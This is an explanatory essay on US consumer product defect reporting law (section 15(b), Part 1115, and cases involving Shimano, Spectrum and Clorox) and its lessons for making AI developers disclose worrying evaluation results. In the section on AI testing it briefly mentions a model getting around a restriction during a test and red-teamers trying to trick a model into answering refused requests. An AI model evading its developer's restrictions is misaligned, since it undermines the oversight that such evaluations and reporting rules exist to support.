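# What product defect reporting duties imply for mandatory disclosure by AI developers

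## What is a defect reporting duty, and why compare it with disclosure by AI developers?

A defect reporting duty requires a company to tell a regulator when its own information suggests that a product it sells could hurt people. Between 2013 and 2022, for example, the bicycle parts maker Shimano received thousands of warranty claims about cranksets (the arms and axle that the pedals turn) that could come apart and break, and it changed their design or manufacture nine times. US law required Shimano to report once its information reasonably pointed to a hazard, even if nobody had proved the cause. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that receives such reports, charged that Shimano had failed to report.

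That account is the CPSC's, from *Shimano Agrees to Pay $11.5 Million Civil Penalty* (2026). Shimano accepted the penalty but disputes that it broke the law (Cyclingnews, *Shimano hits back at claims that it broke the law*).

The duty addresses a gap in knowledge between the maker of a product and everyone else. A cyclist whose crank snaps knows about one failure, but Shimano could compare at least 4,519 reports of cranksets separating by the time it and the CPSC announced a recall in September 2023. Courts have long used this gap as a reason to hold manufacturers liable for defects. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) traces the idea to the judge Roger Traynor, who observed in the era of mass production that manufacturing processes had moved out of the public's sight. It also cites the Supreme Court's later remark that drug makers know more about their drugs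 than the Food and Drug Administration, which has some 11,000 of them to monitor.

The maker also has reasons to keep quiet. A report may lead to a recall, which costs money immediately and makes lawsuits more likely, while the injuries it would prevent are uncertain and would happen to other people. Even well-meaning engineers can easily feel that they have dealt with the problem once they have fixed the next production run, although the new design doesn't help customers who already own the old part.

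The CPSC is poorly placed to find such hazards alone. It oversees thousands of types of product on a budget of about $151 million in 2024, and for 2026 it requested 459 staff, down from about 545 two years earlier. These figures come from a guide by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2023, since updated), which describes the agency as relying on the safety data that companies must send it. The CPSC also generally has to hold an administrative hearing before it can order a recall, so in most cases it negotiates with the company instead, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018) explains. An early report from the company lets that negotiation start while harm can still be prevented.

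Lawsuits also bring out information, and Sharkey emphasizes this "information-forcing" role. But a product liability suit normally requires an injured plaintiff, whereas the CPSC tells companies to report a hazard immediately even if they have received no reports of harm.

### The Act and the agency

The duty comes from the U.S. Congress' *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972), or CPSA. Congress found that products had become so complex, and the people using them so varied, that users often could not anticipate the risks or protect themselves. It created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), an independent body of five members, no more than three of them from one party. President Trump removed three commissioners in May 2025 and another resigned in August, leaving only the acting chairman, Peter Feldman, according to Mondaq's *White House Nominates Karen Sessions as Commissioner*.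 Two more have since joined, judging by the names at the head of Consumer Reports' *CR letter to CPSC on Sensory Gel Squishy Toys*.

Section 15(b) of the Act currently requires a company to "immediately inform the Commission" when the company obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product breaks a safety rule, contains a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

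Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers all have the duty to report. The Act counts importers as manufacturers, so the CPSC has a company it can hold to the duty when the factory is abroad. A distributor receives a product to pass it down the supply chain, and a retailer receives it to sell to consumers. A company that only transports the goods is neither. Covering all these businesses is useful because shop staff who handle returns may notice a pattern before the manufacturer does. A company may stay silent only if it actually knows that someone else has already adequately informed the CPSC.

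The CPSC (1974) issued the first detailed regulations on the duty in February 1974, setting a 24-hour deadline for the first notice. A spokesman called the requirements "unprecedented in the history of consumer protection". Companies had been following the draft informally since the previous August and had already sent in 82 notices covering more than 12 million individual products. In 1978 the CPSC published the rule that, with later amendments, still sets out how it interprets the duty.

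Congress widened the duty twice. In 1990 it added the trigger for an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, which does not depend on finding a defect. The 2008 reform followed a series of recalls in 2007, particularly of toys, that alarmed the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008* (2008). Rubel (2008), a lawyer writing just after the reform passed, describes an expanded reporting requirement, higher maximum penalties for late reports and a new possibility of criminal penalties.

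### What the Act covers, and where software stands

The CPSC's authority depends largely on the meaning of "consumer product". The Act defines it as "any article, or component part thereof" made or distributed for sale to consumers, or for their personal use or enjoyment, whether in a home, in a school, in recreation "or otherwise". The definition excludes articles not customarily made or sold for consumers. It also excludes tobacco, guns, motor vehicles, pesticides, aircraft, boats, drugs, medical devices, cosmetics and food, most of which other laws cover.

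The product must also be "distributed in commerce", which means sold, introduced or delivered for introduction into commerce, or held for sale or distribution after that point. A prototype that breaks in testing and never leaves the building therefore creates no duty to report. This limit hardly matters for bicycle parts, but it matters a great deal for AI because some of the most important findings concern models that the developer has not released.

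Neither definition mentions software, and the Act's list of definitions has no entry for "article". A doll with a language model inside it is plainly an article, but it is much less clear whether a chatbot opened in a web browser is one. The CPSC's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021), a staff paper that the commissioners had not reviewed, said that no statute authorized the agency to regulate AI applications specifically, but that consumer products with AI built into them fell within its authority. The CPSC has taken a similar position on other connected goods. It uses the word "hazardization" to mean a safe product becoming dangerous through a change to its code, as when someone switches on a cooktop remotely and starts a fire. The code matters in that example because of what it makes the cooktop do.

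The CPSC restated its limits in February 2026. Three senators had written to it about AI in toys, citing testimony from parents whose children died after conversations with chatbots (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Klobuchar, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys*). The acting chairman replied that the agency had neither the equipment nor the authority to evaluate psychological or emotional harm, according to Conventus Law (2026). Three days later he told toymakers that the agency "is not a content regulator" and that its mission had always concerned physical injury (Feldman 2026, *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*). He also excluded physical harm unless a product's "physical characteristics or operation" proximately cause it. Toys containing AI remain covered, and he reminded the manufacturers that section 15(b) applies if they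 receive reports of harm.

On this reading, a standalone chatbot or a model offered over the internet almost certainly falls outside the duty in practice. A lawyer could argue that "article" covers a program on a consumer's phone, and that "operation" could include some harm that software causes directly. No court ruling or CPSC statement described here settles the question, but Feldman's account gives little reason to expect the agency to make that argument. Even a broad reading would miss much of what matters, because a model sold only to businesses may not be a consumer product, and a model still in testing has not entered commerce.

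Whether AI is a "product" in tort law, the law under which injured people sue, is a separate question. Sharkey argues that courts should treat it as one because it can cause harm on a massive scale, and that the old test of whether a thing is tangible is no longer adequate. Even if a court agreed, a chatbot would not necessarily fall under the CPSA, which has its own definition of a product. So the comparison is useful mainly because legislators writing new rules for AI could use the design of the duty as a model.

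### What AI developers find in their tests

Such rules would mainly concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Statutes usually identify them by the computing power they use in training, their revenue, or both. The models' behaviour comes from training on very large amounts of data rather than from rules written by engineers. A developer therefore cannot tell from the design everything a new model will be able to do, and has to test it.

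An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or whether its safeguards hold. Testers might put a model in a copy of a company's computer network, sealed off from the internet, and see whether it can break into the protected machines. They might ask it to solve problems involved in growing a dangerous virus, or spend a week trying to trick it into answering requests it is supposed to refuse.

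A dangerous capability is one that could contribute to severe harm, such as the ability to give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A safety failure occurs when a model does something its developer meant to prevent, such as getting around a restriction during a test. A model can have a dangerous capability even when all its safeguards work, and a fairly weak model can have safety failures that matter little.

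Like Shimano with its warranty claims, an AI developer sees its evaluation results first, and outsiders may learn nothing unless it tells them. It also has familiar reasons to stay silent, since a bad result can delay a launch or help a competitor. But warranty claims describe parts that broke in customers' hands, whereas an evaluation is evidence, gathered in artificial conditions, about what might happen later. Failure is also harder to identify in a model. A crankset that snaps has obviously failed, while a model that writes working attack code may be doing exactly what its training made it good at.

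### Three kinds of disclosure

People who call for AI developers to disclose more can mean quite different things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

A harm report follows an injury or loss. Product law requires several kinds of harm report alongside section 15(b). A company must tell the CPSC when a child chokes on a small part of a toy and dies, suffers serious injury, stops breathing for any time or needs medical treatment. Manufacturers must also report certain lawsuits. The AI equivalent would be a notice that criminals had used a model to shut down a hospital's computers.

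A company files a hazard report without waiting for harm to occur. Section 15(b) covers reports of this kind. An AI developer's equivalent would be to tell a government body that its tests show a model giving real help to someone building a weapon, or that a safeguard on a released model does not work, before anyone is known to have exploited the problem. Such a report need not be public. The CPSC generally keeps what companies send it confidential, and the case for confidentiality is even stronger when a report describes how to defeat a safeguard.

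Publishing a safety plan is a routine obligation that no particular discovery triggers. A developer describes how it tests its models, what results would worry it and how it would respond, and it updates the document from time to time. The closest equivalent in product law is probably the certificate of compliance that accompanies many imported goods, which importers have had to file electronically since July 2026. The arrival of a shipment triggers that filing, whether or not anything is wrong. California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers in force since January 2026, requires both published plans and reports of certain incidents.

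The comparison with product safety is most useful for hazard reports. A developer can publish an excellent plan and still withhold a worrying test result. A harm report comes only after people have been hurt, which matters more when the harm is an engineered disease than when it is a broken collarbone.

Congress and the CPSC have spent more than fifty years working out how to make companies report product defects early. They have had to decide how sure a company must be before it reports, how fast it must act, what it is presumed to know, and what penalty it faces for staying silent. The question is which of those features would work for frontier developers that find dangerous capabilities or safety failures in their own tests, and which depend on facts about toys and bicycles that do not hold for AI models.

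## What must a company report, and how sure must it be?

Section 15(b) now gives four grounds for a report, and any one of them is enough. A company must tell the CPSC when it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product on the market:

- breaks a consumer product safety rule, or a voluntary standard on which the CPSC has formally relied;
- breaks any other rule, regulation, standard or ban that the CPSC enforces;
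- has a defect that could create a substantial product hazard; or
- poses an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury.

Deciding whether a product has a hazardous defect or poses an unreasonable risk takes more judgment than checking it against a written rule. The CPSC's main guidance on this is its 1978 rule, *Substantial Product Hazard Reports*, which lawyers usually call Part 1115 after its place in the federal code. Courts have drawn on it when companies failed to report, though it is not a law in its own right.

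### Broken rules and voluntary standards

A company that learns its product breaks a safety rule must report it, even if the company thinks nobody will get hurt. The CPSC can order a recall over a broken rule only if the breach creates a substantial risk of injury to the public, so the duty to report is wider than the power to order a recall.

Congress added the ground covering "any other" rule in 2008. The CPSC also enforces several older laws, on matters such as flammable fabrics, hazardous household substances and poison-prevention packaging. Under Part 1115, a company that broke a standard made under one of those laws had to report only if the breach resulted in a defect that could create a substantial hazard. Congress removed that condition, but the 2019 edition of Part 1115 still included it, and the version current in September 2026 omits the 2008 ground from its list of grounds for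 reporting. A company that relied on Part 1115 alone could wrongly conclude that it didn't have to report, although the CPSC's guidance page for businesses is up to date.

Congress barred prosecutors from using a report made on the new ground as the basis for prosecuting the reporting company under the Federal Hazardous Substances Act, unless the offense requires an intent to defraud or mislead.

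Industry bodies write most voluntary standards, and in most cases the CPSC must defer to them instead of making its own rules, as the Congressional Research Service explains. But a breach is automatically reportable only if the CPSC has "relied" on the standard in a specific legal sense. This means that, since August 1981, the agency has dropped a proposed rule or withdrawn an existing one because it explicitly found that the standard would probably reduce the risk enough and that companies would probably follow it. This has hardly ever happened. The appendix to Part 1115 lists parts of just two standards, one for gasoline-powered chain saws and one for unvented gas room heaters.

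If a product departs from any other voluntary standard, the company must still consider whether the departure is a defect or creates an unreasonable risk. A company whose product meets every standard may also have to report. The CPSC's *Substantial Product Hazard Reports* (2006), a notice amending Part 1115, gives two reasons. A standard may not cover the feature causing the problem, and a manufacturing fault can make a product defective even if its design meets the standard. The agency added that reports about products that comply with its mandatory rules are especially important because they may be the only sign that a rule needs revising.

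### Is there a defect?

When no written rule covers a hazard, the company first asks whether the product has a defect. The CPSC starts with the dictionary meaning, which covers any flaw that makes a product weak, causes it to fail or leaves it inadequate in form or function. A factory error that leaves an appliance's casing electrically live is a clear example. But a product made exactly as designed can also be defective, because the fault may be in the design, materials, packaging, warnings or instructions.

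Some of the examples in Part 1115 go well beyond the ordinary meaning of "defect." Running shoes marketed for long distances are defective if their design could injure the muscles or tendons of people who run that far. The same shoes might not be defective if the company had marketed them for walking. A power tool without adequate instructions and warnings is defective if foreseeable use or misuse could injure someone, even if nobody has reported an injury.

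Another example is a garage exhaust fan. The seller advertises that it will switch on when carbon monoxide reaches a dangerous level, but it doesn't, and nobody knows why. The CPSC counts the fan as defective because people rely on it to remove the fumes. The company can't put off this conclusion by saying its engineers are still looking for the cause.

The CPSC also describes a kite made of material that conducts electricity. If the kite is long enough to tangle in power lines and still be within reach of someone on the ground, it could electrocute that person. The CPSC accepts that the material makes the kite more beautiful but still concludes that the kite has a design defect.

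But a product can be dangerous without being defective. A knife has to be sharp to work, even though its sharpness can badly injure someone. The CPSC concludes that the sharpness is not a defect because its usefulness outweighs the risk. This example matters most for AI because a model's dangerous capabilities may come from the same skills that make it useful.

Part 1115 gives no formula for distinguishing the knife from the kite. One difference is that a kite can fly and look attractive without conducting electricity, whereas a blunt knife is nearly useless. Another is that everyone knows knives are sharp, while a child flying a kite may not know what it is made of.

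Both differences correspond to factors the CPSC considers when deciding whether a risk makes a product defective. It looks at how useful and necessary the product is, what kind of injury it could cause, and who is exposed. It also asks how obvious the risk is, whether warnings and instructions reduce it, and whether the company could have foreseen misuse. Finally, it draws on its own experience and on court decisions, including product liability decisions.

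The CPSC does not assign weights to these factors. When it added obviousness, warnings and misuse to the list in 2006, critics warned that a company could escape the duty by pointing to a single factor, such as careless customers. The agency replied that no single factor cancels the duty if the others reasonably support the conclusion that the product is defective.

### Could the defect create a substantial hazard?

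Some flaws, such as a crooked logo, won't hurt anyone. So a company that finds a defect must also ask whether it could create a substantial product hazard, which in the Act means a substantial risk of injury to the public.

A company can concede that its product is defective and still dispute that the defect creates a substantial hazard. Spectrum Brands did this in *United States of America v. Spectrum Brands, Inc* (2016), a case about coffee makers with glass carafes whose handles kept breaking. Spectrum agreed that the handles were defective but argued that they had never been a substantial hazard. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin found that the company had reported years too late.

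The Act directs attention to three features of a defect, and also allows for others:

- **Pattern.** The CPSC asks where the defect comes from, such as the design, the construction or the instructions, and in what conditions it appears. A design flaw is likely to affect every unit, while a production error may affect only one batch.
- **Number.** This means the number of defective products that companies have distributed. Since 2006 the CPSC has also recognized that the number still with consumers is relevant.
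- **Severity.** The CPSC treats a risk as severe if the possible injury is serious, if it is likely, or both. To judge likelihood, it considers how many injuries people have reported, how they use or foreseeably misuse the product, and whether the users include vulnerable groups such as children or the elderly.

Congress joined these features with "or", which the CPSC takes to mean that any one of them could be enough. Even one defective product can present a substantial risk if the injury it might cause is serious or likely. But a few defective products ordinarily do not present a substantial risk if they could not seriously injure anyone and would probably not cause minor injuries either.

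The word "could" lowers the bar further. A company need only conclude that the defect could create a substantial hazard, not that one exists. The CPSC observes that most defects could create one if enough defective products reach the public, or if the injury is serious or likely. It adds that when a defect first appears, companies usually don't know how many people are exposed or how badly the product might hurt them, so it urges them to report if in doubt.

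Critics of the 2006 change about products still in use reasonably objected that the number in use doesn't affect the risk to each user, since the person who owns the last defective heater is in as much danger as the first buyer was. They also thought the change would encourage manufacturers to keep quiet while old products wore out. The CPSC reworded the sentence to avoid the word "risk" and warned that companies that delayed reporting for this reason would face penalties. The CPSC's underlying point was sensible, because if a hazard appears twenty years after a product went on sale, the original sales figure overstates how many people it could still injure.

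### Is the risk unreasonable?

A company must also report an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, whether or not it can identify a defect. The CPSC expects it to consider how useful the product or its dangerous feature is, how many people are exposed, how bad the injury could be and how likely it is. The company should then ask whether anyone could make the product safer, given the state of engineering and science, the alternative designs and products available, and the feasibility of eliminating the risk. A risk that was reasonable when nobody knew how to remove it may become unreasonable once a competitor sells a safer version.

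The Act does not define "serious injury", and the CPSC reads the term broadly to include any significant injury. It presumes an injury is serious if it involves a fracture, a concussion, a cut that needs stitches, or more than a day off work or school. Companies must also consider long-term effects on health.

This ground overlaps heavily with the test for a hazardous defect, since both weigh usefulness against danger, and the government relied on both in the Spectrum case. It is still useful as a separate ground because a company cannot avoid it by arguing about what counts as a defect. If people are likely to suffer serious injuries that a feasible change would prevent, the company must report even if the product works as designed.

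### How sure must the company be?

On every ground, a company must report once its information "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the product meets the test, which is a much lower standard than proof. Under Part 1115, companies should not delay reporting to determine "to a certainty" whether a reportable problem exists, and the first piece of information about a possible hazard may be enough. For an unreasonable risk, the CPSC expects a report if a reasonable person *could* conclude from the available information that the risk exists. A company may therefore have to report even if it sincerely believes its product is safe.

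A company can have a duty to report even if nobody has been hurt, and CPSC staff advise companies, "when in doubt, report." If a company is truly uncertain whether its information is reportable, it may investigate for a short time first.

For the worst injuries, the CPSC in effect makes reporting the default. A company must report information indicating that a defect or a broken rule has caused, may have caused or could cause a death or a "grievous" injury, such as an amputation or a severe burn, unless the company has investigated and determined that the information is not reportable.

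A company can report without admitting a defect, and may state in its report that it does not think the product is defective or dangerous. Spectrum told the CPSC that its request for a fast recall was a "strategic response to a lawsuit without merit". After a company reports, CPSC staff make their own preliminary assessment. Many reports lead to no corrective action because the staff conclude that the defect does not create a substantial hazard.

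The low standard of certainty makes sense because the company hands over information that only it has, and the CPSC decides what that information means. If companies had to be certain before reporting, they would in effect be deciding for the agency, and the evidence would arrive when it was least useful.

A federal appeals court endorsed this reasoning in 2004, in *United States of America v. Mirama Enterprises, Inc*. Mirama, which traded as Aroma, had distributed 30,000 to 40,000 electric juicers. Twenty-three customers complained after their juicers failed, in some cases exploding and throwing out plastic and sharp metal. One woman suffered permanent damage to her hand and arm. Aroma tested the juicers, could not reproduce the failures, and did not report them.

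On appeal, Aroma accepted that it had broken the law but argued that the government had to prove the juicers were defective before a court could impose a penalty. The judges disagreed, holding that information about a possible defect triggers the duty to report. The CPSC can then either conclude that no defect exists or require a remedy. So a company can break the law by staying silent about a product that turns out to be safe, although the court noted that the CPSC may choose not to seek a penalty in such a case.

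### What evidence must the company examine?

The duty would be easy to avoid if companies only had to count injuries. Part 1115 therefore gives examples of the information that a company should study and evaluate:

- engineering, quality control and production data;
- changes to the design or production process that relate to safety;
- results from independent testing laboratories;
- lawsuits and claims for injury or damage;
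- complaints from consumers and consumer groups;
- information from government agencies; and
- information from other companies, including requests to return products.

Expert reports and scientific studies can also count, as can experience with the product abroad if it is relevant to what the company sells in the United States. None of these automatically requires a report. For example, a manufacturer may strengthen a part simply because a better material has become available. But the company has to consider what the information suggests about safety. In the juicer case, the judges noted that if only complaints counted, companies would have no incentive to report what they learned from their own tests.

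The Spectrum case shows how much a company's own files can reveal. Applica, which later became part of Spectrum, received its first complaint about a broken carafe handle in November 2008. In March and April 2009, its staff examined two returned carafes and found broken catches and fractures where the screw held the handle. They suspected the plastic was too brittle and some of the parts too weak. By May, Applica had at least 60 reports of broken handles, including four of burns. It had also adopted a stronger design, told the factory the change was mandatory and ordered it to scrap its remaining stock.

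The new design did not help customers who already owned the old carafes. The company did not report until April 2012, after a customer had filed a class action. By then it knew of roughly 1,600 broken handles, 66 burns and three cuts.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has sold 40,000 folding step stools and estimates that 36,000 are still in use. Twelve customers complain that the latch gave way while someone was standing on the stool. One person broke a wrist, one was bruised, and the other ten were unhurt. The company takes 20 unused stools from its warehouse and loads them to the advertised weight limit. Three latches give way, and the engineers can't explain why. No safety rule covers the stools, and neither does any voluntary standard the CPSC has relied on.

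*Is there a defect?* There almost certainly is, because the latch sometimes fails to hold the advertised weight. The company doesn't need to know the cause, just as the seller of the garage fan didn't. A weak latch also doesn't make the stool more useful, so the company can't compare it to the sharpness of a knife.

*Could the defect create a substantial hazard?* The warehouse test is more informative than the complaint rate, which is only 0.03% (12 complaints from 40,000 sales), because some customers will throw away a broken stool without telling anyone. Three of the 20 stools tested failed. That is 15%, which would mean about 5,400 weak latches among the stools still in use. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%, assuming that the warehouse stools are typical, but even 3% would be more than 1,000 stools. The failures also follow a pattern,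 since the same part gives way each time, and the broken wrist shows that the injuries can be serious. Any one of these facts might be enough, and together they leave little doubt that the defect could create a substantial hazard.

*Is the risk unreasonable?* A fracture counts as a serious injury. If a 40-cent steel pin would make the latch hold, the company will struggle to explain why customers should accept the risk. It should report on this ground too.

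The company would have to report even without the broken wrist, because someone who falls off a stool could easily break a bone. If all 20 latches had held in the warehouse, the company would have a better argument for staying silent, but silence would still be risky, since Aroma's tests also failed to reproduce what its customers described. If the only complaint were that harmless paint flakes off, the stool would have a defect but no hazard, and the company would not need to report.

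Complaints about pinched fingers would be harder to judge. A folding stool has to fold, and most people can see that a hinge might pinch them, so this case is closer to that of the knife. The company would have to consider how badly the hinge had hurt people, whether many of them were children, and whether a simple guard would prevent the injuries.

### Is the test too vague?

Companies have long complained that the law doesn't tell them clearly when to report. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found some support for this complaint in *The Consumer Product Safety Commission Has No Assurance That Product Defects Are Being Reported...* (1978). By June 1977, companies and the CPSC had identified 495 substantial product hazards, but the agency had not explained the term beyond the Act's definition. GAO concluded that, as a result, industry sometimes did not know when to report. The CPSC published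 Part 1115 six months after GAO's report. Thirty years later, Rubel still objected that the statute contained "no objective standards".

The objection has some force. Part 1115 lists many factors but sets no thresholds, such as a failure rate above which a company must report, so two careful lawyers could give opposite advice about the pinched fingers.

Consumer groups have worried about vagueness for the opposite reason. When the CPSC proposed the extra factors in 2006, Consumer Reports' *Comments to the Consumer Product Safety Commission on "Substantial Product Hazard Reports"* warned that they would "cloud" the duty and leave businesses to weigh factors that the agency should weigh. Other critics said that every new factor gave companies another argument for not reporting. The CPSC received 14 comments, eight in support and six opposed, and the commissioners adopted the changes by two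 votes to one.

The CPSC replied that it was only writing down existing practice, since its staff already used these factors and courts used them in product liability cases. The CPSC's chairman hoped, but had not shown, that a more transparent process would make companies more inclined to report. It is at least as plausible that a longer list helps both companies that want to comply and those looking for an excuse not to report.

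Spectrum went further and argued in court that the reporting requirement was unconstitutionally vague, but the judge was not persuaded. With about 1,600 broken handles and dozens of burns, Spectrum could not easily claim that it didn't know what the law required. The argument might be stronger in a closer case.

Congress also lets the CPSC declare by rule that a product with or without a certain feature is a substantial product hazard, so a company selling one has no factors to weigh. The list, in eCFR's *Products deemed to be substantial product hazards*, includes hand-held hair dryers without built-in protection against immersion in water and certain children's jackets with drawstrings. However, the CPSC can list a feature only if it is easy to observe and already addressed by an effective voluntary standard that most of the industry complies with. The list therefore works for familiar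 hazards but cannot cover one that a company has just discovered.

The CPSC addresses the complaint that the test is vague for new hazards by advising companies to report if in doubt. This advice doesn't make the test more precise, but it lets a company report before resolving every hard question. The drawback is that the CPSC receives many reports about products that turn out to need no corrective action.

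## How soon must a company report, and when is it taken to know?

The U.S. Congress told companies to report "immediately" but did not set a number of hours. The CPSC filled the gap in Part 1115 with three time limits:

- 24 hours to report, once the company has reportable information;
- 10 days to investigate, if it is unclear whether the information is reportable; and
- 5 days, in ordinary circumstances, for safety information to get from the employee who receives it to the chief executive or whoever else is responsible for reporting.

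Weekends and holidays do not count towards any of these limits.

A company may skip the 10-day investigation and report at once. It may also take longer, but then it has to show that the extra time was reasonable, as it might if the only meaningful test takes a month to run. Otherwise the CPSC presumes, at the end of the tenth day, that the company has received and considered everything a diligent investigation would have found. A company that does nothing for 10 days is therefore treated much like one that ran the tests and got a bad result.

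An investigation does not suspend the duty to report. If the company finds clear evidence of a hazard on the third day, the 24 hours start that day.

### The limits on a calendar

Suppose that on Monday, November 2, 2026, an engineer at the folding-stool company opens its first complaint about a latch giving way. The customer was unhurt and doesn't mention how much weight was on the stool, so the engineer can't tell whether the latch is faulty or the customer overloaded it. If every stage takes as long as Part 1115 ordinarily allows, the timetable looks like this:

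| Stage | Working days | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| The complaint reaches the responsible officer | 5 | Tuesday, November 3 to Monday, November 9 |
| The company investigates | 10 | Tuesday, November 10 to Tuesday, November 24 |
| The company reports | 1 | Wednesday, November 25 |

That is 16 working days, or 23 days on the calendar, because the period includes three weekends and Veterans Day.

The company can use all 16 days only if the information stays unclear throughout. Suppose it runs its warehouse test on Thursday, November 12, and three latches fail. It now has reportable information and must report by Friday, November 13, even though eight working days of the investigation period remain. If the latches had failed at 3 p.m. on that Friday, the company would have had until 3 p.m. on Monday.

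The company would get no investigation period if the first complaint had been clear, for instance if the customer had broken a wrist and sent a video of the latch collapsing under a light load. If the engineer told the responsible officer the same day, the report would be due on Tuesday, November 3. Even if the message took the full five days to arrive, the company would have to report by Tuesday, November 10.

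That last date depends on reading Part 1115 in the company's favor. The CPSC treats a company as having obtained reportable information when an employee capable of appreciating its significance receives it, and Part 1115 does not expressly add the five days to the deadline. A cautious company would count from the moment the engineer opened the email and treat five days as the longest internal delay it could hope to defend.

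### What a company is taken to know

All of these limits depend on when the company obtained the information. Because a company can only learn things through people, the CPSC imputes knowledge to it, meaning the agency treats the company as knowing something whether or not its leaders did.

A company is taken to know any information received by an official or employee who could reasonably be expected to appreciate its significance. An engineer who reads about a collapsing latch would normally qualify, while a temporary worker sorting the mail might not. The company is also taken to know something as soon as its chief executive or the responsible officer does. So it can't excuse a late report on the grounds that its engineers didn't pass on a warning. Under the same rule, an AI developer could not plead ignorance of a result that its evaluation team understood, even if the team had not yet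 told the executives deciding on a release.

The CPSC guidance in Justia's *Injury and Accident Law* advises companies to make someone with executive authority responsible for reporting. This is sensible, since a junior compliance officer who has to ask permission may still be waiting for an answer when the 24 hours run out.

A company is also taken to know what a reasonable person in its position would know, including what it would have learned by checking complaints with due care. Without this rule, a company could protect itself by leaving complaints unread or cancelling a test that might confirm them. Congress defined a "knowing" violation, the kind that can lead to a civil penalty, in much the same way. The definition, which CustomsMobile reproduces as part of a CPSC regulation, covers both actual knowledge and knowledge a company could have obtained with due care.

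CPSC staff charged in the *Proposed Settlement Agreement, Stipulation, Order and Judgment, etc.; Shimano, Inc* (2026) that Shimano had "actual and presumed knowledge". They cited the warranty claims and dozens of reports of injuries worldwide. Shimano did not admit this, but it agreed to keep a system for reviewing safety concerns from consumers inside and outside the United States.

Part 1115 is less clear about how far a company must go in looking for hazards when nothing has prompted it. The kinds of due care it describes start with information the company has already received, such as a complaint or news of a death. One could argue that a "reasonable person" would also run the tests that any competent manufacturer runs, but Part 1115 does not explicitly require this. The uncertainty matters more for AI than for stools, because a weak latch will eventually lead to a complaint, while a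 dangerous capability might produce no warning outside the developer's own tests until someone uses it to cause harm.

### When does a test result count as knowledge?

Clorox and the CPSC disagreed about this in a case over Pine-Sol cleaner. According to the staff's charges in the CPSC's *Proposed Settlement Agreement, Stipulation, Order and Judgement, etc.; The Clorox Company* (2026), Clorox's microbiologists wrote a report in early 2019 that described contamination in storage tanks and finished product as "possibly a Pseudomonad". Pseudomonads are a large group of bacteria that includes *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which can cause serious infections in people with weakened immune systems or external medical devices. Clorox later received reports of cloudy cleaner in some stores and from a distributor. It reported to the CPSC in September 2022 and maintains that it did so promptly after identifying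 *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

The staff have a good argument under Part 1115. Microbiologists are well placed to understand what a possible pseudomonad might mean, and a laboratory can usually identify a species in days. If the 2019 finding called for an investigation, the CPSC would presume that after 10 working days Clorox knew what a diligent investigation would have found.

But finding a possible pseudomonad doesn't confirm that a dangerous one is present, and even the staff accept that Clorox took steps to reduce the contamination. The charges also specifically include 37 million units made from January 2021 on, which a report from early 2019 couldn't have described. Clorox settled without admitting a violation, so no court decided when its duty to report began.

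The settlement tries to prevent a repeat by requiring Clorox to decide in advance what will trigger a test for the particular species and when staff must report a possible hazard to more senior staff. An AI developer could set similar triggers for cases where an early evaluation hints at a dangerous capability that only a slower, more expensive evaluation could confirm. Without them, the company could put off the second evaluation and keep calling the result preliminary.

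### What the company must send

The initial report can be short. As far as the information is reasonably available, it should identify the product and its manufacturer, describe the possible defect and the injury it might cause, and name the person reporting. The company can report by any means, including a phone call, but should confirm a spoken report in writing within 48 hours. It should include any details it already has for the full report, but it doesn't have to wait for the rest. This makes a 24-hour limit practical, because few companies could explain a defect fully in a day.

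The full report is much longer, and Part 1115 sets no fixed number of days for it. It has to cover:

- what the product is, including model numbers, date codes, prices, factories, and a picture or sample;
- what is wrong with it and how it could injure someone, with any drawings and test results;
- how many units there are, when companies made and sold them, and how many are now with consumers, retailers, distributors and the manufacturer;
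- how and when the company learned of the problem, with copies or a summary of complaints and injury reports;
- what the company has changed or will change to fix the problem, and when;
- what it has told or will tell customers, including drafts of letters and press releases; and
- any plans for refunds, replacements or repairs.

Staff can ask for any other information they need, and the company must correct and update the report as it learns more. If staff initially judge that there is no substantial hazard, they may tell the company that it has met its duty to report, but it would have to report again if new evidence of a hazard emerged.

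The CPSC's *Required Report Information* (2013) calls for the same information whether or not a company admits a defect. It covers all claims that the product malfunctioned, including warranty claims, and a copy of every engineering change notice. The CPSC therefore sees the records of a redesign even if the company calls it routine.

The chief executive should sign written reports unless he or she has filed a written delegation with the CPSC. The standard form delegates the authority to certify that the information is accurate and complete, so the named chief executive or delegate takes responsibility for the contents.

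### How the chronology becomes evidence

The full report must also include a dated account of the events behind it, beginning with the first information that eventually led to the report. The company thereby gives the CPSC much of what it needs to decide whether the report was late. Staff can compare the dates of complaints, tests and redesigns with the date of the report, and ask when a reasonable company would have realized it had to report.

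If the stool company reported on November 13, its chronology would show a complaint on November 2 and failed tests on November 12, and the company would look prompt. It would look much worse if the engineering notices showed that it had strengthened the same latch in 2024. Staff would want to know why the company made that change and why nobody had told owners of the older stools.

The CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026) describes a case against a treadmill company that had redesigned its products. Between March 2018 and October 2022, the company received at least 874 reports of treadmills unexpectedly speeding up, stopping or changing speed, including at least 71 reports of injuries. It made production changes in February and September 2021 to reduce the danger of falls. The CPSC noted that incidents continued after these changes and charged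 that the company had failed to report immediately. Disputes like this one concern delays of months or years, so the date the duty began matters far more than whether the deadline was 24 or 48 hours.

A chronology can also make a company look slower than it was. A complaint that seemed unremarkable among thousands of others may look like an obvious warning once people know what followed. The duty to report may also arise after the first date in the chronology. The stool company's chronology, for example, would start 10 days before its tests failed. Part 1115 lets companies add an analysis of the events, and a careful company would use it to explain what it understood at each stage and why.

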